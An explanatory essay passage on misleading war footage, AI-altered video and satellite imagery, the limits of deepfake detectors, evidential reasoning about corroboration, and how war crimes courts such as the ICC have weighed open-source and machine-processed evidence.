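A lot of misleading war footage involves no AI, although generated media (material that AI software created in whole or in part) gets the most attention. Full Fact's *Video of 2020 market fire in UAE reshared as strike on Israel* (2026) gives a typical example of real footage with a false place and date. A detector of synthetic media should pass this video because it shows a real fire. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025), a test of commercial detectors on political deepfakes, mentions the related problem of an authentic image with a deceptive caption. Investigators usually expose recycled footage by finding an earlier copy.

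In a staged scene, the camera accurately records an event that people arranged to deceive viewers. Russian soldiers have staged such scenes in Ukraine since at least September 2025, according to *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026) from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group that maps the front line. The soldiers slip into places Russia has not seized and raise flags for open-source mapmakers to find. The soldiers, flag and location in such a video are real, but the conclusion that Russia controls the place is false.

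Someone can alter an image so that software misreads it while a person still reads it correctly. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026), a survey, warns that makers of synthetic media can adapt it to evade detectors, and a munition detector could have the same weakness. A human reviewer is good protection when the object is recognizable by eye, but helps much less with radar data, where nobody can see the damage directly.

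### Flags in villages that Russia had not taken

In June 2026 some Russian sources began using AI to insert soldiers holding a flag into real video of a settlement, so that no soldiers had to infiltrate it. ISW counted at least 35 suspected videos of this kind from 1 June to 30 August, with 8 in June, 13 in July and 14 in August. Commercial detection software judged with high confidence that at least 10 of them were AI-altered. The software's recall can't be calculated from these figures, because nobody has established how many of the rest are fake. ISW thinks the true total is higher than the software's count, because such tools sometimes miss alterations that a trained observer can see. In one video a soldier had improbable proportions and suddenly vanished, and in another a flag melted into a roof.

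Analysts normally check a video's location by matching its buildings and roads to satellite images. Here the match is correct but doesn't expose the fabrication, because the background really is the claimed settlement. Some of the bloggers supplied maps to make the matching easier. A monitor that mapped territorial control by detecting flags and locating the background could do both steps correctly and still put the front line in the wrong place.

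ISW describes the practice as a grassroots effort by several military bloggers and a subset of units. Some units may have wanted to convince their own commanders that they had met a deadline. One source claimed that a Russian general dismissed a regimental and a battalion commander after their unit published such a video. But the false claims also reached the top of the army. On 27 August, Russia's chief of the general staff announced the capture of Pyskunivka, and the detection software flagged several scenes that supposedly showed Russian soldiers there. ISW had another reason to doubt the videos, since it assessed that Ukraine still controlled most of the settlements at the end of August.

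### Altered satellite images

AI has made satellite imagery easier to fake, but the idea is older. DW's *Fake satellite images distort Iran conflict* (2026) calls such fakes a new type of deception in the war that the United States and Israel fought with Iran, but Strick (2026), in *OSINT Field Notes #13*, describes two earlier cases. In 2014, Russian state television broadcast a picture supposedly showing a fighter jet firing at the airliner MH17. In an aerial image of a Dutch air base that a researcher bought in 2013, trees, fields and invented roads had replaced a weapons store.

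Recent doctored images have hidden real sites and exaggerated or invented damage. On the Russian service Yandex Maps, copied squares of forest covered a military site near St Petersburg, while other providers' images showed buildings and paved areas. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, a doctored image exaggerated the damage to India's Adampur airbase. In March 2026 the *Tehran Times* published before-and-after images of an American radar supposedly destroyed in Qatar. The base was in Bahrain, and someone had used AI to make the second image from an older Google Earth picture. Dawn's *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US Iran war disinformation* reports that one sign of the forgery was a row of cars parked in identical positions in both images.

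Strick notes that separate satellite images showed real damage to the Bahrain base from an Iranian attack. A fake picture can therefore accompany a partly true claim, and exposing the picture doesn't refute the claim. Lead Stories' *FAKE 'After Image' Does NOT Match Actual Destruction* (2026) describes a similar case in Gaza. A fake "after" image from May 2026 showed a mosque's minaret still standing in a ruined neighborhood. Satellite images from April 2024 and drone footage from November 2025 showed that the minaret had fallen and the mosque was almost entirely flattened. The neighborhood was in ruins, as the fake image showed, but the image understated the damage to the mosque.

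Google added AI alteration to its satellite images in 2026 and paused it in July after journalists, human rights advocates and open-source analysts objected, as Brumfiel (2026) reported in *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky*. But other image generators remain available. A monitor's best defense is to take its images directly from the satellite operator's archive, as the radar tools for Ukraine do with Sentinel-1 data. This keeps out doctored social media pictures that can mislead a newspaper. The operator or a government could still alter an image before releasing it, so important findings also need to be compared with another operator's data.

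### How well detectors of synthetic media work

Detectors usually perform best on files straight from a generator, but the videos that reach an archive have often been compressed again by several platforms. Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Perception Gap*, tested 18 research detectors under more realistic conditions. Their 10,000 clips included footage of war, crime and disasters, and about 70 percent were AI-manipulated. The team re-encoded each clip between 1 and 20 times, using settings it had measured on real uploads to six platforms.

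No detector caught more than 15 percent of the fakes at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of real videos. The table shows four of the detectors at their default settings. The last two columns, calculated from the published rates, give the factors by which a flag and the absence of a flag change the odds that a video is fake.

| Detector | Fakes flagged | Real videos flagged | Odds of a fake after a flag | Odds of a fake after no flag |
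|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaveRep | 11.9% | 0.5% | × 24 | × 0.89 |
| Skyra-RL | 27.5% | 2.5% | × 11 | × 0.74 |
| D3 | 73.9% | 43.9% | × 1.7 | × 0.47 |
| FIRE | 100% | 100% | × 1 | it flags everything |

A flag from WaveRep is fairly strong evidence that a video is fake, although the factor of 24 is rough because it depends on only about 15 wrongly flagged videos. The absence of a flag, which someone might report as the video having "passed", is very little evidence that it is real. If an investigator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a video is fake, a flag raises this to 73 percent, while no flag lowers it only to 9 percent.

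Liu and colleagues found that WaveRep's AUC fell from 0.93 to about 0.5, no better than guessing, after the same videos were re-encoded five times. WaveRep looks for fine patterns that generators leave behind, and compression erases them. D3 examines how successive frames change, and compression hardly affected it, but it was never very accurate. Its false positive rate was 39 percentage points higher on real videos with ordinary camera faults, such as a lens moving in and out of focus, than on other real videos. Ivy-xDetector, which is built on a language model that can interpret images, caught only about a third as many fakes when they showed war, crime, disasters or surveillance footage. Real footage of such events is often chaotic and blurred, so a fake with the same faults looks plausible.

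A second benchmark produced similar results with different videos. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, used nine generators to create fake videos from the first frames of real crisis footage. They then simulated sharing on social media by re-encoding the clips, shrinking them, lowering the frame rate and adding an invented news badge. For five configurations of detectors based on multimodal language models, average recall of the fakes fell from 46.0 to 1.4 percent. Adding just the badge to re-encoded clips cut recall from 29.9 to 14.0 percent, even though a badge is not evidence of where a video came from.

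Detectors scored higher in some other tests. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, report that the best commercial detector was 82 percent accurate on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of deepfakes that circulated on social media in 2024, and that a simple open method reached 81 percent when they tuned it better. Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026), in *VendorBench-100*, compared 36 detectors on 100 difficult images, and the five commercial services had the strongest typical performance. Commercial tools may therefore do better than the research detectors in the table. But accuracy figures can mislead, because 79 of the 100 images in VendorBench-100 were fake, and a program that called every image fake would have been 79 percent accurate.

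### Why a score of 0.9 is not a 90 percent chance

Many detectors give each item a score between 0 and 1. This score can be read as the probability that the item is fake only if the detector is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 90 percent of the items it scores at 0.9 are fake. Developers can calibrate a detector by comparing its scores with the correct labels on a set of examples and adjusting the scores accordingly.

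The conversion may not hold for a new generator. Biswas (2026), in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, found that the raw scores of three face-manipulation detectors were least trustworthy for the generators whose fakes they recognized worst (the correlation between calibration error and AUC was between −0.95 and −0.98). Calibrating with labeled examples from the same generator worked well even for weak detectors, reducing the average error to between about 1 and 6 percentage points. But when Biswas calibrated the main detector on familiar material and applied it to unseen generators, the error was again largest where the detector was weakest. An investigator with a suspicious war video seldom knows which generator made it, and is even less likely to have labeled examples from that generator.

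As with the damage scores for Ukraine, even a well-calibrated score has to be adjusted to the local base rate. If half of the calibration material was fake, a score of 0.9 multiplies the odds that a video is fake by 9. In an archive where only 2 percent of the videos are fake, a video with that score has a 16 percent probability of being fake.

This factor of 9 is a likelihood ratio, the probability of getting the result if the item is fake divided by the probability of getting it if the item is real. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026) notes that forensic scientists widely regard the likelihood ratio, usually in logarithmic form, as the proper way to report the value of evidence to a court. With this ratio, the expert measures the strength of the evidence and leaves the court to weigh everything else.

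### Genuine evidence dismissed as fake

On 28 February 2026, American strikes hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. Iranian authorities reported around 170 deaths, including at least 110 schoolchildren. A few days later, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves, and some opposition accounts immediately called it AI-generated. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) reports that later checks confirmed the photograph was authentic. It also describes Saeed Ismail, a displaced man from northern Gaza who was raising money online to feed his family. Users of the social network Bluesky accused him of being an AI creation because the English embroidery on his blanket was misspelled, which is common on cheap textiles.

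Once people know that software can produce realistic fakes, anyone faced with a genuine recording can claim that it is fake. Lawyers call the advantage this gives dishonest people the liar's dividend. Fakes can also be used to discredit genuine evidence. After heavy rain flooded thousands of tents in Gaza in November 2026, social media users shared an AI-generated picture of a film crew around a flooded tent as proof that the media had staged the suffering (Driver, *AI image attempts to cast doubt on Gaza flooding hardship*).

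People are not good at resolving such disputes by eye. In the study by Liang and colleagues, reviewers judged real crisis clips to be generated 22.8 percent of the time. Liu and colleagues asked 212 students and 13 AI specialists about 22 clips, and both groups were right only slightly more than half the time. Detectors can make such disputes harder to resolve, because someone who wants to discredit a video can try several and publish only a result that flags it. If five detectors each wrongly flag 10 percent of real videos, independently of one another, the chance that at least one will flag a given real video is 41 percent (1 − 0.9⁵).

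An accusation of forgery is easy to make, but answering it can require the original file, platform records, laboratory work and an expert. Dashti points out that this imbalance can hurt either side in a trial. If judges require a full forensic examination whenever someone says "deepfake", they will lose evidence and time. If they ignore the objection until someone proves the forgery, a poorly funded defense may never be able to challenge a fake.

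### A proposal for the International Criminal Court

In 2026 Dashti proposed a three-stage procedure for objections of this kind, which he calls "synthetic doubt". It uses powers that judges of the International Criminal Court (ICC) already have under the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty.

1. The party offering the item makes a baseline showing. It explains what the item is, where it came from, how someone collected and preserved it, and whether anyone used AI to enhance or change it. The more depends on the item, the stronger this showing has to be.
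2. The objector gives specific reasons for doubt. These might be a missing original, an unexplained edit, versions that contradict each other, or a credible detector alert about a particular face or audio segment. It isn't enough to say that deepfakes exist, to point out that the file has no content credentials, or to submit a screenshot of a detector score.
3. The judges carry out a review in proportion to the doubt and to the item's importance. They might ask for a better copy or the collection notes, hear an expert on a narrow question, or require corroboration. If a serious doubt about a central item remains, they can reduce its weight or, exceptionally, exclude it.

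Dashti wants the judges to ask whether anyone can reproduce a detector's result. He also warns against treating the result as a calibrated probability that the material is fake, which fits the evidence on calibration well.

Asking the accused for reasons at the second stage might seem to violate Article 67 of the Rome Statute, which protects the accused from any reversal of the burden of proof and from "any onus of rebuttal". Dashti answers that the objector has to identify a problem but doesn't have to prove it, and that the reasons given determine only whether the judges look more closely, not whether anyone is guilty. An item isn't proven authentic just because it survives a vague objection. The defense can still attack its weight, and the prosecution must still prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The prosecution must also give reasons, to the same threshold, when it challenges defense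 evidence. Dashti also compares the requirement to the court's Rule 79, under which the defense must give notice of an alibi without having to prove it.

These arguments are mostly convincing, but the comparison with an alibi has a weak point. An accused person knows where he was on the day of the crime, whereas a commander who hears a clone of his own voice giving an order knows the recording is false but may have no idea how anyone made it. If the forgery is good, he can't point to a strange shadow or a break in the metadata, so the threshold would be hardest to meet for the best forgeries.

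Whether the procedure respects Article 67 therefore depends largely on the first stage. The accused has nothing to rebut if judges demand a solid history for a decisive recording before anyone objects. But if they accept a thin history and then reject his denial as too general, he in practice has to rebut the recording. It would be safer to let a specific denial trigger the review when a recording is central to the case. Many guilty defendants would make the same denial, but a recording that could decide a verdict deserves careful review anyway.

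No ICC chamber has yet ruled on a fully developed objection of this kind, so the proposal remains untested. Dashti's procedure also has two gaps that matter for monitors. It can't expose a staged event in a genuine recording, and it doesn't cover investigators' analysis software, such as pattern detection or automated geolocation. It could help a court decide whether a video of a submunition is real, but not whether the monitor identified the submunition correctly.

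### When a second source helps

Suppose an investigator is examining a claim that a shell hit a market on 12 March, and thinks that the odds are 1 to 50 before seeing any evidence. A video appears online that is ten times more likely to exist if the claim is true than if it is false. This likelihood ratio of 10 raises the odds to 10 to 50, or a probability of 17 percent. Then a commercial satellite image shows a new hole in the market roof, with a likelihood ratio of 20. If the sources are independent, the ratios multiply:

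final odds = starting odds × LR₁ × LR₂ = (1/50) × 10 × 20 = 4

The satellite image alone would have raised the probability to only 29 percent, but the two sources together raise it to 80 percent. Two moderately good sources can support a conclusion that neither could support alone.

Independence here means that if the claim is false, the error in one source makes an error in the other no more likely. More exactly, the second ratio has to take the first source into account:

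LR₂ = Pr(second source | claim true, first source) / Pr(second source | claim false, first source)

A repost of the video fails this test. People share false videos as well as true ones, so once the video is online, a second copy is about equally likely whether the video is true or false. The repost's likelihood ratio is therefore about 1, and the probability stays at 17 percent. An analyst who treated three copies as three sources would calculate odds of 10 × 10 × 10 / 50, or 20 to 1, and report a probability of 95 percent.

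The same mistake is possible when software tests the copies. Guillaro, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*, collected 9,646 copies of 162 images, about 60 copies of each. A detector can score these copies very differently, depending on how degraded each one is. A simple way to combine the scores is to multiply their likelihood ratios. This assumes independence, which the team acknowledges does not hold in practice. Its own method gives less weight to badly degraded copies and improved balanced accuracy by about 8 percent over a plain average. Collecting copies can therefore give a better reading of one image, but the copies still don't count as separate sources.

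Copies are harder to recognize when they come from respected publishers. In early 2026 several newsrooms found AI-generated pictures of Iran in their own material after journalists grew suspicious of images from an agency called SalamPix. Baig and Kietzmann (2026) report in *How fake images from Iran misled media outlets* that their employer, DW, was among those fooled. The Decoder reports that *Der Spiegel*, *Die Zeit* and *Süddeutsche Zeitung* also published fakes that had reached them through an Iranian agency network. A reader who saw the same event in three publications could reasonably have felt confident, even though all three could have depended on one supplier. Similarly, two map services may have bought the same picture from one satellite company. Investigators therefore need to trace each item back to whoever recorded it before they count sources.

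Agreement between a model and the source of its training labels is another case of false corroboration. Suppose a UN analyst and a damage monitor each flag 90 percent of destroyed buildings and 5 percent of intact ones. A flag from either has a likelihood ratio of 18, and if their errors were independent, two flags would have a combined ratio of 324. But if the monitor was trained on that analyst's labels, it may also have learned the analyst's mistakes, such as confusing building sites with ruins. If it repeats half of the analyst's false alarms, its flag adds a ratio of just 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and the combined ratio is about 32. For a building that was in the training data, the monitor may reproduce the label and add no evidence. The radar tool of Dietrich and colleagues, which was trained on UN labels, therefore provides weaker support for a UN damage assessment than the method of Racek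 and colleagues, which used no labels.

Independent evidence can also be slow to arrive. During the war with Iran, the satellite company Planet Labs lengthened the delay on its images of the region from four days to two weeks, according to The Decoder. In the war's first two weeks, the *New York Times* identified more than 110 AI-generated fake images and videos. A monitor that publishes findings within hours may have to label them as uncorroborated until other images are available.

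No number of recordings can rule out an explanation that would have produced all of them. Suppose seismometers, cameras and satellites all show an explosion in a village, and army A is accused of shelling it. Suppose also that if A did not shell the village, there is a 5 percent chance that army B staged the explosion to blame A. Staging would produce the same recordings, so the probability of getting them without an attack by A is at least about 5 percent. The combined likelihood ratio therefore can't exceed about 20, even with a hundred genuine recordings from a hundred different owners. To exceed that limit, investigators need evidence that would look different if B had staged the attack, such as the direction the shell came from.

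## How war crimes courts have treated open-source and machine-processed evidence

War crimes judges have very few formal rules for deciding how far to trust a video or satellite image. The International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for war crimes and other mass atrocities, sets no technical conditions for such evidence. Under Article 69(4) of the Rome Statute, its judges may rule on whether an item is relevant or admissible, considering its probative value and whether it might prejudice the trial.

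### A flexible test

An item is relevant if it makes a disputed fact more or less likely. Its probative value is how much it helps to prove that fact, which depends largely on whether the item is authentic and reliable. Prejudice is harm to the fairness of the trial, for example from an anonymous recording that the accused cannot test. White (2023), in *Closing cases with open-source*, finds broadly the same three-part test across the international criminal courts. A separate rule, Article 69(7), covers evidence obtained by violating the Statute or human rights, such as a video from a phone whose owner gave up the passcode under torture. Judges exclude such evidence if the violation casts substantial doubt on its reliability, or if using it would seriously damage the integrity of the proceedings.

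Judges exclude little evidence and settle most disputes by deciding how much weight an item deserves. ICC judges used to rule on the admissibility of many items when a party offered them. In recent trials they have let the parties submit everything and assessed it at the end of the trial, which lawyers call the submission approach. This saves time. The trial of Alfred Yekatom and Patrice-Edouard Ngaïssona, two militia leaders from the Central African Republic, produced nearly 20,000 exhibits, according to Opinio Juris' *The Trial Judgment in Yekatom and Ngaïssona* (2025). Spending five minutes on the admissibility of each would have taken more than 200 eight-hour days.

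ICC case law gives investigators very little guidance in advance. Developers building a monitor today can't learn from it which logs to keep or what error rate judges would tolerate. White calls the courts' standards for digital evidence "largely opaque", partly because judges rely on experts and corroboration and so seldom need to discuss technical details. ICC judges have also said that they consider every item but may not discuss each one in the judgment. An investigator who learns from a judgment that the original file mattered may be years too late to get it.

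Supporters of flexibility reply that detailed rules would soon be out of date. States completed the Rome Statute in 1998, a year before the first commercial camera phone went on sale, as McDermott, Hausknecht and Liefgreen (2026) point out in *New evidence, new challenges*. Supporters also note that strict admissibility rules developed largely to keep weak but damaging evidence from lay juries, while the ICC has only professional judges, who must give written reasons. These are good arguments against fixed conditions for admission, but they don't justify silence about weight, since judges can admit an item and still explain what made it more or less convincing.

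### Lubanga and the age of child soldiers

Thomas Lubanga led a militia in the Ituri region of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. ICC prosecutors charged him with conscripting, enlisting and using children under 15 in 2002 and 2003, so they had to prove the children's ages. According to WITNESS's *From the DRC to the ICC*, this was hard because few children had documents and witnesses risked retaliation. Doctors' methods for estimating age were also unreliable for malnourished Congolese children, because they were based on well-fed European and American populations.

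Prosecutors therefore relied partly on video clips, arguing that some of the recruits shown were visibly under 15. International Justice Monitor (2009) reported that a witness whose identity the court protected commented on the clips in court. One clip showed Lubanga at an alleged training camp, and the witness said the youngest recruits there were about nine years old.

The defence argued that nobody can reliably tell a child of 12 or 13 from one of 15 or 16 from video alone. The trial judges, quoted in an ICC opinion from the later appeal, accepted that this was often very difficult and used the videos only where they showed children who were clearly under 15. This worked like a high threshold on a detector, missing some real cases to avoid false ones. But the judges had no measurement of how often people misjudge age from video, so they couldn't know whether their margin was wide enough.

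The videos had become more important during the trial. According to a defence brief filed with the ICC, the judges set aside the evidence of all nine witnesses the prosecution presented as former child soldiers. International Justice Monitor suggests that the shortage of credible testimony may have made the judges rely more on video and documents.

The judges convicted Lubanga in March 2012, and a majority of the appeals judges upheld the conviction in December 2014. Judge Anita Ušacka dissented, noting that no expert had assessed anyone's age and citing research in which even medical experts' estimates of age from images were far from accurate. She would have accepted a good video as proof of age for six- or seven-year-olds, but wanted much fuller reasons for findings about older children.

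She also objected that the trial judges had first decided in general that a witness could estimate ages, and had then accepted that witness's individual estimates with little further examination. A court could make the same mistake with a monitor by accepting its overall accuracy and then treating each of its findings as proved.

### Two cases that left the videos untested

In August 2017 the ICC issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud Al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, relying heavily on videos posted online that appeared to show his involvement in killing prisoners. Judges issue a warrant if there are reasonable grounds to believe a person committed a crime, a far lower standard than conviction requires. They also hear only the prosecution at that stage, so nobody argued that the videos were fake or incomplete.

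The court issued a second warrant in July 2018, after another video appeared. This time the prosecution submitted an expert report that found no traces of forgery or manipulation, and the judges referred to it when they assessed the video's authenticity. Such a report is useful, but an expert can miss traces in a good forgery or in a file that platforms have compressed several times. Al-Werfalli died before he could appear in court, so the defence never questioned the expert.

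At the trial of Ahmad Al Faqi Al Mahdi, the prosecution used video to show the destruction of shrines in Timbuktu, Mali, in 2012. The judges convicted him in September 2016, but he had pleaded guilty and did not contest the footage. They still had to be satisfied that the facts supported his admission, which is much easier when the accused agrees about what a video shows.

### Al Hassan and videos without formal authentication

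The first serious challenge to these Timbuktu videos came in the trial of Al Hassan, a member of the Islamic police that enforced the rules of the armed groups occupying the city. The defence disputed the authenticity and integrity of several videos that nobody had formally authenticated, but the trial chamber found them reliable in its judgment of June 2024 (ICC, 2024).

McDermott and colleagues list the chamber's four reasons. A witness recognized the places where some of the videos were filmed, and a geolocation expert independently identified the same likely places. Another expert used metadata to establish when the files were last modified. Finally, other videos that had been authenticated showed similar scenes. The first two reasons support each other well, because a witness's memory and an expert's comparison of buildings are unlikely to fail in the same way. The other two are weaker,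 because a modification date does not show when the scene was filmed, and a forger could imitate genuine videos.

All four reasons concern whether, where and when the events happened, not who was responsible. One ICC judge whom McDermott and colleagues interviewed gave the example of a film of a man being flogged in the market at Timbuktu, which clearly shows the flogging but leaves the flogger's identity unclear.

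The defence also questioned how the experts had worked. In an ICC (2021) transcript, an image-comparison expert says he examines the disputed picture first, because seeing a clearer picture of the known person or object could influence what he sees in the disputed one. When asked, he agreed that reading someone else's geolocation analysis beforehand would cause the same problem. A lawyer could make equal use of his answer when cross-examining a reviewer who had seen a detector's label before watching the video.

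### Facebook messages and phone records

The judgment of 24 July 2025 against Yekatom and Ngaïssona contains the ICC's most detailed discussion of machine-generated records so far. The prosecution submitted about 943 items related to Facebook and 104 related to phone records (Irving and Rewald, 2025, *Digital Evidence Before the ICC*). Irish authorities had obtained the Facebook data from the company, and Central African authorities had obtained the phone records from four telecommunications firms. The judges accepted the material as authentic partly because of these companies' involvement. They dismissed the defence's claims of tampering with the Facebook data as speculation.

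The judges also refused to presume that Facebook messages are false because people use the platform to spread disinformation. But they gave the messages little weight without testimony from someone who took part in the exchange or otherwise knew about its contents. Facebook data alone cannot establish who wrote a post, and an IP address is not enough to show where the writer was. Phone records can likewise show that one number called another at 14:05, but not who was using either phone.

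For phone records, however, the judges adopted a presumption of reliability. They gave four main reasons:

- Companies generate, transfer and check the records automatically in the ordinary course of business.
- People with enough expertise oversee the process.
- Nobody can alter the records in their raw form.
- The network has its own interest in keeping them accurate.

The other side can rebut the presumption with specific examples of irregularities in how someone collected, stored, formatted or transmitted the records.

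Phone records are a poor precedent for a monitor's findings, although a prosecutor may one day argue that the same presumption should cover both because software produces both automatically. A phone network records an event inside its own equipment, while a damage monitor infers from a radar echo that a building has probably collapsed. A phone company also has a reason to find its errors, because customers complain when it charges them for calls they didn't make, whereas residents of a wrongly flagged building may never see the map. The irregularities that can rebut the presumption all concern how people handled the data, so they don't include a detector mistaking a drainpipe for a munition when the data was handled perfectly.

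The judges also treated questions about how a phone record was produced as matters of reliability, separate from authenticity. The same distinction would help with AI monitors, since a detector's score can be authentic and still wrong.

In another 2025 judgment, against Ali Muhammad Ali Abd-Al-Rahman, a militia leader from Darfur in Sudan, the ICC declined to rely on a Facebook expert's evidence. McDermott and colleagues explain that lawyers had questioned the expert about material they had not properly introduced. A court can make little use of an expert's opinion about a source item it doesn't have.

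### Flight MH17 in The Hague and Strasbourg

On 17 July 2014 a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. The District Court of The Hague tried four men for murder and for causing the crash, and gave judgment in November 2022. The charges fell under ordinary Dutch criminal law, so this was not strictly a war crimes case, but the evidence was of the kind used in war crimes cases. *Expert Evidence and Digital Open Source Information* (Gillett and Fan, 2023) cites the judgment as an example of a national court using open-source photographs and video.

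Some of these images showed a Buk missile launcher on a trailer and on the road. Russia had publicly claimed that videos were falsified, and lawyers for Oleg Pulatov, the only defendant with legal representation, disputed much of the evidence. The judges compared the images with intercepted calls, phone mast data and witness accounts, and concluded that the launcher had come from Russia and had fired from farmland near the village of Pervomaiskyi. They convicted three of the men in their absence. They acquitted Pulatov because the evidence, though good on the launcher's route, did not prove that he had contributed to the launcher's use.

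The European Court of Human Rights considered the same disaster, along with the wider conflict, in *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*. The court decides whether states have violated human rights, but it cannot convict anyone. At the admissibility stage in 2022, Russia objected to a photograph that existed in two versions. The judges accepted an explanation for this and added that Russia's references to "potential" fakery fell well short of establishing that anyone had fabricated the picture.

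In its main judgment of 9 July 2025, the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the downing of Flight MH17 and for widespread violations in Ukraine. It did not have to decide exactly who fired the missile, because it considered Russia responsible for both its own forces and the separatists. Russia had stopped taking part in the case, and the court can draw conclusions from a state's failure to provide information that only the state holds. A criminal court can't draw such conclusions from a defendant's silence, so prosecutors may need more evidence to prove the same facts.

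### Convictions in national courts

National courts have used online images to help convict many more people than the ICC has. *Putting Principles into Practice*, by Minogue, Allen and colleagues, lists several cases, most of them from countries where judges may consider almost any evidence. They include two Swedish cases that relied on material posted to Facebook. The Södertörn District Court ruled against Mouhannad Droubi in 2015, and the Örebro District Court ruled against a man named Saeed in 2019.

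A third Swedish case shows how images can help to date an event. In 2017 the Stockholm District Court sentenced Haisam Omar Sakhanh to life in prison for his part in the 2012 killing of seven captured Syrian soldiers. The *New York Times* had published a video of the killing. Sakhanh did not deny being there, but said he was carrying out a sentence passed by a rebel court. Online material helped establish that the soldiers were killed less than two days after their capture, which the judges concluded was too short a time for a fair trial.

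The dispute in Sakhanh's case was about what the video meant, which appears to be typical. McDermott and colleagues cite Hausknecht's research on national prosecutions, which found that defendants challenge the relevance of such recordings, and what they show about guilt, much more often than their authenticity. Fighters often filmed themselves or posted the pictures, so it would have been hard for them to deny being there. A monitor's finding about a ruined building doesn't show who was responsible, so it leaves much more to prove.

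### Software that arranges evidence and software that reaches a conclusion

In Al Hassan's trial, the prosecution used a digital platform by SITU, a New York practice that builds visual reconstructions for human rights cases. SITU's *ICC Digital Platform and the Al Hassan Case* describes how the practice modelled Timbuktu, partly from laser scans by the ICC's forensic team. The prosecution placed old video footage inside a detailed 3D model of the Islamic police headquarters, a former bank, so everyone in the courtroom could compare the walls and windows in the video with those in the model.

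Software of this kind arranges evidence. It can still mislead, for instance if someone adjusts the camera position until a poor match looks convincing. But the judges have the video and the building's measurements, and can reject the match without understanding the program. SITU says the platform set an important precedent. That is a reasonable claim about how lawyers can present evidence, but the platform didn't set a precedent for accepting a machine's conclusions.

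The trial in Kyiv over the shooting of protesters near the Maidan, the city's central square, on 20 February 2014 involved a more ambitious reconstruction. Lawyers for victims' families worked with SITU and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, who used software to synchronize videos of the shootings, partly by their sound. The team combined the videos with a 3D model of the street and autopsy records to estimate where the shots that killed three protesters came from. In October 2023 the court convicted four former riot police officers and acquitted a fifth. The court also had ballistic and other evidence, so the convictions don't amount to a ruling that the reconstruction was reliable.

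This case falls between arranging evidence and reaching a conclusion. An expert can check the synchronization by finding a flash or a falling object that appears in two clips and comparing the times. The estimated line of fire is harder to check by eye, because it depends on the victim's posture at impact and the bullet's path through the body. If the shooter was 50 meters away, a 5-degree error in the angle would move the estimated firing position by more than 4 meters, enough to put it at a different window.

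The Special Tribunal for Lebanon, which tried the case of former prime minister Rafik Hariri's killing, went furthest in drawing conclusions from large amounts of machine-generated data. In 2020 it convicted Salim Ayyash, largely on patterns in phone records. For example, if two phones repeatedly appear in the same places at the same times, one person may be carrying both. Analysts drew the conclusions and explained them in court, and the defence could check each step against the underlying records.

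Prosecutors also use AI before a trial begins. White describes OTPLink, an ICC portal that uses AI to review and sort the evidence people submit. McDermott and colleagues mention Project Harmony, under which the prosecutor's office has developed tools, some using machine learning, to filter evidence. These tools produce leads, and a judge would normally see only the items that people selected afterwards.

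None of these decisions turned on the output of a classifier, meaning software that assigns an item to a category such as "destroyed" or "cluster munition". There appears to be no published ruling by a war crimes court on whether such an output can prove a disputed fact. Gillett and Fan wrote in 2023 that the ICC had relied on digital open-source information of any kind for a critical finding in very few cases, if any. (National courts have more experience with conclusions reached by software.)

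The closest guidance on error rates comes from a Yugoslavia tribunal case over whether Croatian forces under General Ante Gotovina unlawfully shelled four towns in 1995. The trial judges assumed that a shell aimed at a military target would land within 200 meters of it, and treated impacts farther away as evidence of unlawful shelling. The appeals judges found no evidence to support that margin or its uniform use in all four towns, and reversed the finding that the attacks were unlawful. Judge Ušacka cited this ruling in her Lubanga dissent.

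The same reasoning should apply to an AI monitor. If a prosecutor claims that a detector is wrong only 3 percent of the time, the court needs evidence for that figure and for its accuracy in the district in question. The appeals judges in Gotovina stressed that a highly technical conclusion needed a basis in the evidence, and error rates for neural networks are at least as technical. Later judges could still limit the ruling to weapons, which were its subject.

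### A mock hearing on a video from Yemen

English courts had never ruled on a war crimes case of this kind, so the Global Legal Action Network, a legal nonprofit, and Bellingcat, which investigates using online sources, staged a mock hearing. Experienced barristers argued the case by live webinar on 19 February 2021 before Joanna Korner, a serving English judge who later joined the ICC. Minogue and colleagues, three of whom worked for the legal network, describe the exercise.

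The case combined a real airstrike and a real video with an invented defendant. On 7 May 2018 the Saudi-led coalition bombed the Office of the Presidency in Sana'a. A 2-minute-20-second video posted on Twitter showed people trying to rescue someone from the rubble before a second explosion. The defendant, a Saudi pilot, admitted flying the mission but said the strikes came at 7 a.m., when no civilians were present. The prosecution said they came at about 10:30.

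Both sides agreed that nobody knew who had filmed the video, that it was not the original, that Twitter had removed the metadata, and that someone had joined two segments. The defence added that the uploader was biased against the coalition and that search algorithms might have hidden footage that helped the pilot. It also argued that the prosecution's expert was neither independent nor properly qualified. A Bellingcat analyst played this expert under an invented name, but used his own credentials and a real analysis of the video. He had worked out the location from visible landmarks and the time from light and shadows.

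On 16 March the judge admitted the video. She accepted open-source video analysis as a field of expertise, comparing it with police officers' evidence on drug prices or gang membership, which can rest on practical experience. The analyst qualified even though he had no technical knowledge of metadata or digital alteration. She found enough support for the video in his analysis, other posts about the attack, a doctor's account of the casualties, the visible damage, the pilot's admission, and the short time between the strike and the upload. She excluded the speech in the video because it would have been more prejudicial than useful.

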